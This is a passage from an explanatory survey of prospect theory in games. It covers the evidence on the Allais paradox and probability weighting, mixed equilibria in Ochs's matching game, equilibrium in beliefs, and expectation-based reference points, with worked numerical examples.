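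*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that bears on expectation-based loss aversion, a formal version of this account in which people compare each result with what they had expected from the option they chose. This model also predicts the Allais pattern, but it implies that people dislike mixtures of simpler options. The gamble in choice 1 is such a mixture, with a 66% chance of getting the sure 2,400 and a 34% chance of playing a gamble with a 33 in 34 chance of paying 2,500. Prospect theory allows a liking or a dislike for mixtures, depending on the probabilities. In a sample of 2,102 online participants, people liked mixtures over much of the range tested, which is evidence against expectation-based loss aversion as a general explanation.

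### How general the pattern is

The same experiment also counts against the standard weighting function. With an inverse-S curve from the 1992 formula, prospect theory predicts an Allais pattern for every combination of probabilities. McGranaghan and colleagues tried 20 combinations and asked people how large the top prize must be for the two options to be equally good. The Allais pattern weakened as the risky option's chance of success fell, and it clearly reversed at 30%, the lowest chance they used. Neither prospect theory in its usual form nor the expectation-based model allows the most common combination of answers, though that combination accounted for only 15% of observations.

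Earlier experiments gave similar results. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 of them from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It is more likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's version, where the two prizes are 2,400 and 2,500.

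In their reanalysis of those 81 experiments, McGranaghan and colleagues subtracted the share choosing the safe option in choice 2 from the share choosing it in choice 1. The difference averaged 17 percentage points in the 34 experiments that used Allais's original probabilities and −3 points in the other 47. It was 65 points in the 1979 experiment. The Allais problem therefore shows that some people's choices violate expected utility theory, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect at other probabilities.

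Part of the variation may come from noise, since people might answer more erratically in choice 2, where the options are harder to tell apart. Erratic answers pull the shares towards 50:50, which can create a gap between the choices even if nobody's underlying preference changes, or hide one. This is why McGranaghan and colleagues relied mainly on stated amounts.

### Measuring the weighting function

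The usual method is to find the sure amount c that a person considers as good as a chance p of winning x. Then

w(p) = v(c) / v(x)

The estimated probability weight depends on the value function, v. The 1992 students' median price of $14 for a 5% chance of $100 implies a weight of 0.14 if v is a straight line, but 0.18 if v is a power function with an exponent of 0.88. Researchers therefore either estimate v and the weighting function, w, together from many prospects, or first measure v with questions in which the weights cancel out. Estimating both functions for each person takes a lot of data, and *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* warns that a very general model can fit one set of choices closely but predict new ones badly.

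The inverse-S shape still appears in recent experiments where people read a description of the odds. In the main experiment of *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked 184 people to value chances of winning or losing $25. On average, they overweighted chances of 10% and 25% and underweighted chances of 75% and 90%, for both gains and losses.

The steepness of the curve depends a good deal on the procedure. Oprea mostly used a price list, where people choose repeatedly between the lottery and a rising sure amount. When he had people state a value directly instead, their valuations at high probabilities were further from the lottery's average payout. He also cites earlier work in which people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes showed the opposite of the usual weighting. A function fitted to written odds may therefore be wrong for players who learn from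 experience what their opponents do.

### Weighting without probabilities

Oprea's main finding started a dispute about what these measurements mean. He described each lottery as 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In the version he called a mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50. A mirror involves no risk, so valuing this one at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake that costs the participant money.

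People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. The usual pattern of over- and underweighting was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. In a student sample with stakes five times as high, these figures fell to 82% and 54%. People whose valuations departed further from the average payout in mirrors also tended to depart further in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of people showed the usual weighting pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting is a mistake people make when something is hard to value.

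Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed his data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of the mirrors matched their true value, while the median valuation of the lotteries followed prospect theory. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier experiments, about 3% did.

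Confused answers can look like probability weighting. Someone who answers at random from a list from $0 to $25 will give about $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10% chance of winning $25 and far too little for a 90% chance. In the group with the most comprehension errors, the median valuation of a 10% chance was around $11. With a straight-line value function, that would imply a weight of 0.44, compared with 0.19 from the 1992 formula.

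In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea argues that the result depends on using the median. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the average valuations of mirrors still depart from their true values in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task. About three-quarters of all departures are in that direction. He also points out that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along, and that the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remains in the error-free group.

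The reply shows that some people who passed the questions still misvalued mirrors in a systematic direction. But a few careless answers can shift an average, and careless answers tend to shift it in this same direction. Even in the error-free group, 12.4% gave incoherent valuations. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, if the same people were careless in both tasks. The reanalysis therefore seriously weakens the claim that people treat lotteries and mirrors alike, though it doesn't rule out that difficulty contributes to probability weighting.

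Simple choices between two options should help, because random answers there pull results towards an even split rather than towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. So far the results conflict. Oprea cites a follow-up by Vieider in which people chose almost identically between lotteries and between mirrors. Wu, one of the critics, found large differences. In his experiment, people were more willing to take a risk for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but this pattern disappeared with mirrors.

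Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding that the same distortions appear without risk, but rejects the conclusion Oprea draws from it. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the weights as rational. They based their theory on general features of perception, such as how people respond to changes in brightness or temperature, so they would have expected these distortions without risk. Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference", which Oprea uses only for what is truly in a person's interest, while most economists use it for whatever the person chooses.

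Wakker argues persuasively that a model for predicting behaviour should include mistakes that people make reliably. But where a fitted curve applies still depends on what causes the weighting. If the cause is difficulty, the weighting should weaken when the odds are easier to work with or when players gain experience. Oprea cites earlier studies in which it did decline with experience.

### Does rank matter?

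A separate dispute concerns the cumulative rule, under which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger tested this rule in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020). They slightly raised one outcome of a three-outcome prospect and asked how far the lowest outcome could fall before the person was no better off than at the start. They then varied the third outcome so that the raised one changed rank.

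Suppose a prospect pays X with a 40% chance, Y with a 30% chance and Z with a 30% chance, and Z is the lowest of the three. If X is above Y, the 1992 weights give Y a weight of w(0.7) − w(0.4), or 0.164. If X drops just below Y, Y becomes the best outcome and its weight rises to w(0.3), or 0.318. The weight on Z is 0.466 in both cases. With a straight-line value function, a $5 increase in Y should therefore offset a $1.76 cut in Z in the first case and a $3.41 cut in the second.

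Bernheim and Sprenger found no sign of such a jump. The usual parameters predicted changes about ten times as large as any they observed. They also showed that the weights responded unevenly to changes in probability, which rules out the possibility that there was no jump because the weights closely follow the true probabilities. The 1979 rule doesn't fit the results either, because people did not choose dominated options in the way it predicts. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people dislike prospects with many different outcomes, and that the certainty effect is a special case of this.

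The Allais problem cannot settle the dispute between the two versions of prospect theory, because both can explain it. Their predictions differ when an action can lead to three or more payoffs, so the dispute matters most for games with such actions.

Abdellaoui, Li, Wakker and Wu replied in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim and Sprenger's Experiment* (2020). They argue that the task measured a shortcut rather than preferences. A person who sees the same chance of X in both options can ignore it and weigh the gain in Y against the cut in Z, without considering the rank of X. They say that earlier experiments with procedures that avoid such shortcuts did find rank dependence, and they reject the proposed alternative on both theoretical and empirical grounds. Their objection is plausible, because Kahneman and Tversky had already described people cancelling what two options share in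 1979. But it also limits the cumulative rule, which will fail wherever shared outcomes are easy to see if people always cancel them in those cases.

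## A matching game with unequal prizes

In the disease and Allais problems, one person chooses between options with stated odds. In a game, the odds depend on what other people do, so the way one player weights probabilities can change how another player behaves. Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, had people play a small game that makes this easy to see. Row picks top or bottom while Column picks left or right, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

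| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wins at top-left and bottom-right, and top-left pays four times as much. Column wins 1 in the other two cells.

The game has no pure equilibrium. If Row plays top, Column prefers right. Row then prefers bottom, Column switches to left, and Row returns to top. As with the two drivers on the lane, neither framing nor weighting changes this if the reference points are fixed. Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, note that pure equilibria are the same with or without prospect theory. The equilibria could differ if a cell paid out a lottery ticket, because the ticket's value can depend on the model, but in Ochs's game the only uncertainty is about what the other player will do.

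### Finding the mixed equilibrium

Let q be the probability that Column plays left. Top gives Row a chance q of winning 4, and bottom gives a chance 1 − q of winning 1. Row is willing to play either action only if the two are equally good. With neither effect, that means

4q = 1 − q

so q = 0.20. Column's two prizes are equal, so Column is willing to mix only if Row plays top exactly half the time.

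Suppose Row values outcomes with the 1992 value function and a reference point of r = 0, but uses the true probabilities. The prize of 4 is then worth 4^0.88, or 3.39. The condition becomes 3.39q = 1 − q, and q rises to about 0.23.

The result changes more if Row counts from the smaller prize, so that r = 1. Winning 4 is then a gain of 3, winning 1 breaks even, and winning nothing is a loss of 1. Row is indifferent when

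2.63q − 2.25(1 − q) = −2.25q

which gives q = 0.32. Most of this increase comes from loss aversion. If Column plays left 20% of the time, top leaves Row with nothing in 80% of rounds and bottom in only 20%, so a loss-averse Row avoids top unless Column plays left more often. With a straight-line value function, q = λ/(3 + 2λ), which is 0.20 without loss aversion and 0.30 at λ = 2.25.

With weighting only, the condition is

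4w(q) = w(1 − q)

In the 1992 formula, the weights of q and 1 − q have the same denominator, so it cancels. That leaves (1 − q)/q = 4^(1/0.61), or about 9.7, and q = 0.093. With both effects and r = 0, the 4 in the condition becomes 3.39 and q is 0.12.

These calculations assume that Row compares top with bottom, weighting only Column's probabilities. Under this assumption, Phade and Anantharam (2017) prove in *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that a competitive game with two players and two actions each has exactly one equilibrium for any fixed reference points. The next table adds the case with both effects and r = 1, and gives the average amount Row wins per round.

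| Row's preferences include | Column plays left | Row's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 20% | 0.80 |
| Framing only, r = 0 | 23% | 0.84 |
| Framing only, r = 1 | 32% | 0.97 |
| Weighting only | 9% | 0.64 |
| Both, r = 0 | 12% | 0.68 |
| Both, r = 1 | 25% | 0.87 |

### Why Row's preferences change Column's play

Only Row's preferences differ between the lines of the table, yet Row plays top half the time in every line, because each player's mix has to keep the other player indifferent.

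Suppose Column plays left 20% of the time and Row starts to overweight small chances. Row gives the 20% chance a weight of 0.26 and the 80% chance a weight of 0.61. Top is now worth 1.04 to Row and bottom 0.61, so Row plays top every time. Column would respond by playing right. They can reach an equilibrium only if Column plays left 9% of the time, which is rare enough that Row no longer prefers top.

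Curvature makes the large, unlikely prize less attractive, which is the opposite of weighting's effect. Row now values the prize of 4 at only 3.39 times the prize of 1. At q = 0.20, top is worth 0.68 and bottom 0.80, so Row prefers bottom, and Column has to play left more often to make Row indifferent.

Loss aversion even raises Row's average winnings. At r = 1, Row will mix only when Column plays left 32% of the time, and left is the only action that lets Row win 4. Row could win more by playing top every time against that mix, but Column would then switch to right. Overweighting lowers Row's average winnings, because Column can keep Row willing to play top while playing left only 9% of the time.

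The two effects can also offset each other. With r = 0 and the 1992 formula, the odds against left are 4^(a/γ), where a is the exponent of the value function and γ is the weighting parameter. If a and γ are equal, the effects cancel exactly and Column plays left 20% of the time, as in the standard theory. A researcher who observed only this game could estimate the ratio a/γ but neither number separately. Changing the prize from 4 to another amount x wouldn't help, because the odds would be x^(a/γ). The researcher would need a separate measurement of the value function, or a version of the game in which Row can lose money.

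### Play in the laboratory

Ochs had people choose a probability for each action instead of a single action. Their play depended on the size of their own prizes. Row players favoured top, where the large prize was, and Column players chose left more than 20% of the time.

Column's behaviour is evidence against probability weighting alone, which predicts fewer choices of left. Framing predicts more, and so does the model with both effects if Row measures gains and losses from the smaller prize. None of these models explains Row's behaviour. They all predict that Row plays top 50% of the time, because Column's prizes are equal and only that mix keeps Column indifferent, whatever weighting or value function either player has.

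A simpler explanation for both departures is that people may choose the better action more often without choosing it every time. If Column plays left 30% of the time, top pays Row 1.20 on average and bottom 0.70, so Row has good reason to play top more often. If Row plays top 55% of the time, left wins for Column in 45% of rounds and right in 55%. Playing left too often then reduces Column's winnings only slightly, so the mistake can persist. Prospect theory might still describe how these players value the prizes, but the frequencies alone are weak evidence for it.

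### When mixing changes the value

If the reference point is fixed, an equilibrium still exists under the framing effect. Replacing each payoff x with its value v(x) gives an ordinary game with different numbers in the cells. A player's total value is still the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its probability. Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game if players can mix, therefore still applies.

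Probability weighting violates an assumption behind that theorem. Under expected utility, a mix of two actions is never better than the better one or worse than the worse one, a property called betweenness. So if two actions are equally good, every mix of them is equally good too, and a player is willing to use whatever mix the equilibrium requires. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, prove that cumulative prospect theory satisfies betweenness only when the weights equal the true probabilities.

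In their first example, a person chooses between a 34% chance of $20,000 and a 17% chance of $30,000. With a value function of x^0.8 and Prelec's weighting function at α = 0.6, the first gamble is worth 969 and the second 932. If a device instead picks the first gamble with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17, the person has a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000. This mix is worth 1,023, more than either gamble, because the person overweights the 1% chance of the larger prize.

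However, this person has to commit to the device. If it picks the second gamble and then lets them reconsider, they will switch to the first because they prefer it. Phade and Anantharam use the term "black-box strategy" for a plan that a machine or a trusted third party carries out without asking the player again.

A mix of two gambles can also be worth less than either one. In an example from Kerim Keskin, one gamble offers an even chance of 4.598 or nothing, and the other an even chance of 3.299 or 1. With a straight-line value function and α = 0.5, each is worth 2.000 but an even mix of the two is worth 1.985, so a person with these preferences would rather take either gamble than toss a coin between them.

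In 1990, the economist Vincent Crawford published an argument based on that reluctance. Suppose a game has no pure equilibrium, and one player dislikes mixing. Any equilibrium would have to include mixing, but that player always prefers some pure action to the required mix. So the game has no equilibrium in the usual sense. The argument applies to any theory of choice in which people can dislike such mixtures, including prospect theory.

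Phade and Anantharam produce the problem with a small change to Ochs's game. They keep Column's payoffs but raise Row's payoff at bottom-left from 0 to 3. Row has a straight-line value function, a reference point of 0 and Prelec's weights with α = 0.5, while Column uses the true probabilities. If Column plays right less than 34% of the time, Row's best plan is to play top for certain. Above 34%, it jumps to playing bottom at least 99.6% of the time. Column will mix only if Row plays each action half the time, which is never Row's best plan. So no pair of deliberate mixes is an equilibrium.

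Di Gaetano, Greco and Rindone (2013), in *On prospects and games*, give a condition for this. They study games where Row's payoffs are ranked as in the changed game, with the largest at top-left, then bottom-left, bottom-right and top-right. They replace the 1992 weighting function with a simpler curve of similar shape. If the game has no pure equilibrium, a mixed one can exist only if Column's probability of playing left under expected utility is no higher than the point where the weighting curve crosses the true probability. Below that point the curve is concave, so Row can gain from mixing. In the changed game, Column would play left 50% of the time under expected utility, but Prelec's curve crosses at about 37%, which fits the lack of an equilibrium. If Row's payoffs are instead 6, 3, 2 and 1, Column would play left 25% of the time under expected utility, and an equilibrium can exist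 if the curve crosses at one third.

Ochs's original game has a different order of payoffs, so their condition doesn't apply directly. But with r = 0 and the 1992 parameters for both effects, the game has an equilibrium in deliberate mixes, so weighting can remove an equilibrium but doesn't always do so. When Column plays left about 14% of the time, an even mix is worth 0.79 to Row, compared with 0.74 for top and 0.67 for bottom. Row prefers to randomise for the same reason that the person choosing between $20,000 and $30,000 did.

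### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's solution was to treat Row's mix as Column's belief about what Row will play, and Column's mix as Row's belief about what Column will play. In this equilibrium in beliefs, Row may have firmly decided to play top even though Column is unsure. Each player's belief may give positive probability only to plans that are best for the other player.

This restores an equilibrium in the changed game. If Row compares only the two actions and not mixes of them, they are equally good when Row thinks there is about a 62% chance that Column will play left. Both actions are then best replies, so Column can believe that Row is equally likely to play top or bottom, even if Row does not randomize.

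Keskin (2016) proved in *Non-cooperative game theory under prospect theory* that an equilibrium of this kind exists in every finite game whose players follow cumulative prospect theory. In the version that Phade and Anantharam describe, players weight the probabilities of their opponents' actions but value a mix of their own actions at the plain average of those actions' values, so any mix of two equally good actions is as good as either one. The reference point may depend on the players' strategies if it changes continuously with them. Metzger and Rieger prove existence in the same way for both the 1979 and 1992 versions of prospect theory.

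A reference point that jumps can still leave a person with no best plan. In an example from Metzger and Rieger, a person can take either 1 or 2 for certain. Their reference point is 1 if there is any chance that they will take the 1, and 2 otherwise. Taking the 2 therefore feels like a gain only if they might have taken the 1. The person wants that chance to be as small as possible but not zero, and any positive chance could be made smaller. This problem comes from framing alone and doesn't need a second player. A reference point given by expected outcomes can also move, as in the next version of Ochs's game.

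*Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences* also defines a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. Phade and Anantharam's results imply that in Ochs's game with fixed reference points, the mixed equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium, so a mediator would not change the prediction. In larger games, probability weighting can split the set of correlated equilibria into separate pieces, which cannot happen under expected utility.

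Chance events that affect the payoffs are another source of uncertainty. *Noncooperative Games With Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2025) shows that games with such events have equilibria and gives methods for computing them. The failure in the changed game arises differently, because Row's own mix creates part of the risk.

### Which probabilities should a player weight?

Row can receive 4, 1 or nothing, and the chance of each depends on both players' mixes. In Di Gaetano and colleagues' model, Row weights these final chances, including the part that comes from Row's own mix, whereas in Metzger and Rieger's model Row weights only Column's probabilities. Di Gaetano and colleagues argue that their approach is closer to the original idea of a decision weight, which concerns how much an event affects the appeal of a prospect.

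The two methods can predict different play even when both give an equilibrium. In Ochs's game with both framing and probability weighting and r = 0, Column plays left 12% of the time if Row weights only Column's probabilities, and 14% if Row weights the final chances. In the changed game, only the first method gives an equilibrium.

The better method depends on how people play. Ochs's participants had to choose a probability for each action, so a model of deliberate mixing suits his experiment. A striker taking a penalty picks a side, and the probabilities describe what the goalkeeper expects, so the method based on opponents' actions makes more sense. Experiments on games with mixed equilibria give some support to the second view. Average choices across players sometimes match the equilibrium mix, even though individual players' choices often do not and many people's choices depend on their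 own earlier ones.

Di Gaetano and colleagues note that equilibrium in beliefs predicts very little about a single player, who may take any action that is a best reply. If Row is indifferent, both top and bottom fit the theory. Researchers can test it only when they can measure beliefs or use average choices in a large group in their place.

Phade and Anantharam also combine the two approaches. They let each player commit to a deliberate mix while opponents remain uncertain about which mix it is, and prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium. In the changed game, Column plays left 66% of the time. Column thinks Row is about equally likely to have committed to top for certain or to a mix that plays bottom 99.6% of the time. Both options are best for Row, and together they give Column an even chance of facing top or bottom.

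Phillip Leclerc's 2014 thesis uses a similar definition and also proves existence, with reference points that can vary continuously within fixed limits. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) reports that Leclerc found no equilibrium in deliberate mixes for Ochs's game. In his equilibrium in beliefs, Row plays top half the time and Column plays left about 5% of the time, well below the 12% and 14% calculated here for r = 0, where an equilibrium in deliberate mixes also exists. His result must therefore depend on a different reference point or different parameters, so it doesn't hold generally for this game under prospect theory.

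### Can players choose a dominated action?

An action is dominated if another one pays more whatever the opponents do. The 1979 version of prospect theory could predict that people would choose a dominated lottery ticket, and the cumulative version was meant to prevent this. Metzger and Rieger argue that in games, the cumulative version can predict a dominated choice where the 1979 version does not.

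Under the 1979 rule, a player gives each combination of opponents' actions (a column of the payoff table) the same weight for all of the player's own actions. An action with a higher payoff than another in every column therefore gets a higher total value. Under the cumulative rule, a column's weight can differ between the player's actions, because it depends on how each action's payoffs rank and on whether they are gains or losses.

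In their example, a player called Sally has a reference point of 7. One action pays 5 whatever her opponent does. Another pays 6 if the opponent plays left and 7 if the opponent plays right, so it dominates the first. Each side has a probability of one half, to which Sally's weighting function gives a weight of 0.354. The 6 counts as a loss and the 7 as a gain, so both outcomes get that weight and the two weights add up to only 0.707. Metzger and Rieger set v(x) = x, which makes the better action worth

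0.354 × 6 + 0.354 × 7 = 4.6

The sure 5 has a weight of 1 and is worth 5, so Sally picks the dominated action.

But this calculation gives the reference outcome a value of 7, whereas prospect theory normally sets it at 0. If v(x) = x − 7, the sure 5 is worth −2. The better action is worth 0.354 × (−1), or about −0.35, because its second outcome equals the reference point and adds nothing. Sally now chooses the better action. Phade and Anantharam require the reference outcome to have a value of zero, and under that condition raising any outcome with positive probability always improves a prospect. The example therefore shows why the value function should be zero at the reference point. It doesn't show that standard cumulative prospect theory selects actions dominated by another pure action.

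Their other example involves a mix, with a reference point of 0:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 3 |

An even mix of top and bottom pays 1.5 on average in either column, so it dominates middle in money terms. Suppose the opponent plays each column half the time. With a linear value function, the mix is worth 3w(0.5) to the player and middle is worth 1, so the player prefers middle if w(0.5) is below one third. At γ = 1/3, which Metzger and Rieger use, w(0.5) is about 0.20 and the mix is worth about 0.60.

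This result is sound, but it needs unusually strong weighting. The 1992 parameter gives w(0.5) = 0.42, so the mix is worth 1.26 and the player prefers it to middle. The player prefers middle only when γ is below about 0.47. An ordinary risk-averse person can also choose middle without any weighting. With a utility of √x, for example, the mix is worth 0.87 and middle is worth 1. Choosing middle gives up some money on average for certainty, which is very different from choosing an action that pays less in every case.

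### Simulated players

The calculations so far show where play could settle, but not whether players would get there. Waldner and colleagues simulated repeated play in March 2026. They used prospect theory to model people, and modelled AI agents as learners that maximise their average payoff. Each pair played 50,000 rounds, with no memory of earlier rounds in some runs and a memory of the last two in others.

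The paper models people in two ways. "Learning" players estimate the payoffs from experience, form beliefs about the opponent, and then apply the 1992 value and weighting functions. "Aware" players know the payoffs from the start and assume that the opponent will make the best reply to whatever they choose. That assumption leaves no uncertainty, so aware players use the value function but no probability weighting.

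In Ochs's game, two aware players both chose each action half the time. The simulation's random tie-breaking explains this better than a mixed equilibrium does. Column's best reply is right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom, and Row gets nothing in either case. Column faces the same problem, so both players see a tie and the program picks their actions at random. The result would be the same without loss aversion or with a different large prize, so it isn't evidence about framing or probability weighting.

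Most of the other pairs without memory ended near one of two mixes. Row played top about half the time in both, while Column played left about half the time in one and about 10% of the time in the other. With some reference points, Row played top more often, about 80% of the time. With a two-round memory, the pairs also settled near other mixes, including one where Column played left 20% of the time. None settled at Leclerc's figure of 5%.

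One of these points is close to the 9% and 12% from the calculations with r = 0, but the match may be a coincidence. The simulated players' reference points changed with their own past payoffs, their opponent's payoffs or the value they expected from the game. The players also chose the action with the higher estimated value, or picked almost at random when the two values were within 0.1 of each other. How often they chose each action therefore depends partly on the learning and tie-breaking rules.

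In the version without memory, the action that learning players preferred under prospect theory differed from the one with the higher expected payoff in nearly half of decisions for two of the three moving reference points. In matching pennies, a similar game with equal prizes, the figure only approached 10%. Small distortions are most likely to change the preferred action when two actions are nearly equal in value, and curvature and probability weighting distort values more when the prizes are unequal.

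Waldner and colleagues also simulated a game they attribute to Crawford, and every pair settled on pure strategies. They read this as support for his argument that players who violate expected utility may refuse to mix. But with the payoffs they print, Row gets 2 or 0 from top and 0 or −1 from bottom, so top is better whatever Column does. Column's best reply to top is right, so top and right is a pure equilibrium under expected utility too. The two AI agents, which had no prospect theory preferences, also settled on pure strategies. A test of Crawford's argument needs a game with no pure equilibrium, such as the changed version of Ochs's game.

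## The same game when players compare results with expectations

When the model included framing alone, moving Row's reference point from 0 to 1 raised the share of rounds in which Column plays left from 23% to 32%, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either reference point. Using any fixed number is also doubtful, because what Row hopes for depends on what both players do. If Column almost always plays left, Row expects to win 4 by playing top and is disappointed to get nothing, but if Column almost never plays left, Row hardly expects the 4 and isn't disappointed to miss it.

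Driesen, Perea and Peters make a similar objection in *On loss aversion in bimatrix games* (2010). They base it on Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article, which described a frame as a person's conception of the "acts, outcomes, and contingencies" that go with a choice. In a game, the contingencies include the other players' strategies, so Driesen, Perea and Peters conclude that a modeller should work out the reference point together with the equilibrium.

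### Reference points from inside the game

Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion Equilibrium*, had already proposed a way to do this. A result x at or above the reference point r counts as x, and a result below it counts as x − k(r − x). With k = 0 there is no loss aversion, and with k = 1 losses count double, which corresponds to λ = 2. The reference point has to equal the average value of the player's results, calculated with that same reference point. For a chance p of winning x and otherwise nothing, this means

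r = px − (1 − p)kr, so r = px / (1 + k(1 − p))

At k = 1, an even chance of winning 4 is worth 1.33, not 2. In a loss-aversion equilibrium, every player's reference point meets this condition and no player gains by changing strategy.

In Ochs's game, Row is indifferent when top and bottom are both worth r:

4q − (1 − q)kr = r

(1 − q) − qkr = r

With k = 1, q is about 0.26 and r is about 0.59. As k grows, q approaches one third. Row still plays top half the time.

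Shalev proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind if players keep the reference points they had at the start. Games with several stages are harder if reference points change along the way. Suppose a player with k = 1 has an even chance of getting nothing, and otherwise chooses between 21 for certain and an even chance of 40 or 10. Beforehand, a plan to gamble is worth 8.3 and a plan to take the 21 is worth 7. If the player avoids the zero and their reference point changes, the gamble is worth 20, so they take the 21 instead. Some games have no equilibrium in which players always stick to their plans. This problem doesn't arise in Ochs's game because both players move once and at the same time.

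Driesen and colleagues point out that Shalev's reference point depends heavily on what a player believes about the opponent, and that it can differ between equilibria of the same game. They propose two rules that are more cautious. Under the maximin rule, a player finds the worst result of each action, considering only what the opponent might actually do, and uses the best of these as the reference point. In Ochs's game, either action can leave Row with nothing, so the reference point is 0. Row then has no losses, and q stays at 0.20 if the value function is a straight line.

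Under the safety-level rule, the reference point is the highest average value a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, with loss aversion included. For Row this is again 0.59 at k = 1, so the prediction matches Shalev's. The two rules agree here because the mix that makes Row indifferent is also the mix that holds Row to the lowest payoff.

A safety-level equilibrium always exists. A maximin equilibrium exists if at least one player has at most two actions, but it can fail to exist in larger games because the reference point jumps when the opponent drops an action. In one example where each player has three actions, a reference point of 0 leads to play that implies a reference point of 4, and a reference point of 4 leads to play that implies 0.

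Driesen and colleagues also ask when a player benefits from an opponent's false belief that the player is loss averse. Row benefits in Ochs's game. If Column wrongly assumes k = 1 and plays left 26% of the time, Row's average payoff from top is 1.03, compared with 0.80 when Column knows Row is not loss averse.

### Comparing a result with everything that might have happened

In the best-known model of expectations, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, assume that people care about both the outcome itself and how it compares with what they had recently expected. The reference point is the whole list of possible outcomes. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels half of a $50 gain and half of a $50 loss.

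For modest sums, the simplest version adds η(x − r) to the value of x when x is above an expected outcome r, and subtracts ηλ(r − x) when x is below it. η sets how much these comparisons matter. Because x also has value apart from the comparison, a loss relative to r counts (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) times as much as an equal gain. With η = 1 and λ = 2, that ratio is 1.5.

The prediction then depends on when people form their expectations. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin use the example of someone who faces a 50% chance of a $100 bill and can buy insurance. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the most this person would pay is different in three situations:

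| Situation | Highest price for insurance |
|---|---|
| The risk is a surprise, and they had expected to pay nothing | $50 |
| They expect the decision but can only make it at the last minute | $60 |
| They commit to the decision long before the outcome | $75 |

The second situation calls for a personal equilibrium, a plan that the person will still want to carry out once they expect to do so. Suppose they plan to pay $65 for insurance. At the last minute, going without it costs $50 on average and offers an even chance of a $65 gain or a $35 loss compared with the plan. That comes to −50 + 32.5 − 35 = −52.5, which is better than −65. They would therefore skip the insurance, so planning to buy it is not a personal equilibrium. At $55, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the person then picks the better one, called the preferred personal equilibrium.

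Choice-acclimating equilibrium applies to the third situation. By the time the outcome arrives, the person has got used to their choice, so each option is its own reference point. Insurance at $65 brings no gain or loss relative to that point and is worth −65, while going without it is worth −50 + 25 − 50 = −75. This person would like to commit in advance to insurance that they would refuse at the last minute.

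### Loss aversion that acts like probability weighting

Take a chance p of winning x and otherwise nothing, and suppose the choice is its own reference point. The average payout is px. With probability p(1 − p), the person wins x and compares it with nothing, which adds ηx. With the same probability, they get nothing and compare it with x, which subtracts ηλx. In the remaining cases, the result matches the expectation. The total is

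px + p(1 − p)ηx − p(1 − p)ηλx = x[p − Lp(1 − p)], where L = η(λ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is a weighting function:

w(p) = p − Lp(1 − p)

This weight equals 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1. When L = 1, it is p². The person uses the true probabilities correctly but chooses exactly like someone who distorts them and has no loss aversion. In this case, the framing effect and the weighting effect are two descriptions of the same choices.

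Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) prove the general result in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* and credit Delquié and Cillo (2006) with an equivalent one. The result holds for any number of outcomes, with w applied as in cumulative prospect theory. It requires that the choice be its own reference point, that the gain-loss part be a straight line on each side of zero, and that L lie between −1 and 1. With η = 1, the last condition means that λ is between 0 and 2.

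The limit on L requires the overall ratio of losses to gains, 1 + L/(1 + η), to be below 2. The pooled estimate of 1.955 meets this limit only if η is below about 0.05. If η is 1, the same ratio gives L = 1.91, and a 5% chance of winning $100 is worth about −$4. The person would rather have no chance, because hoping to win makes getting nothing feel like a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin defend this prediction with the example of a prisoner whose small chance of release makes staying in prison harder to bear, and with experiments in which people valued a gamble below its worst outcome. They also concede that people may not foresee the disappointment and would then accept the chance.

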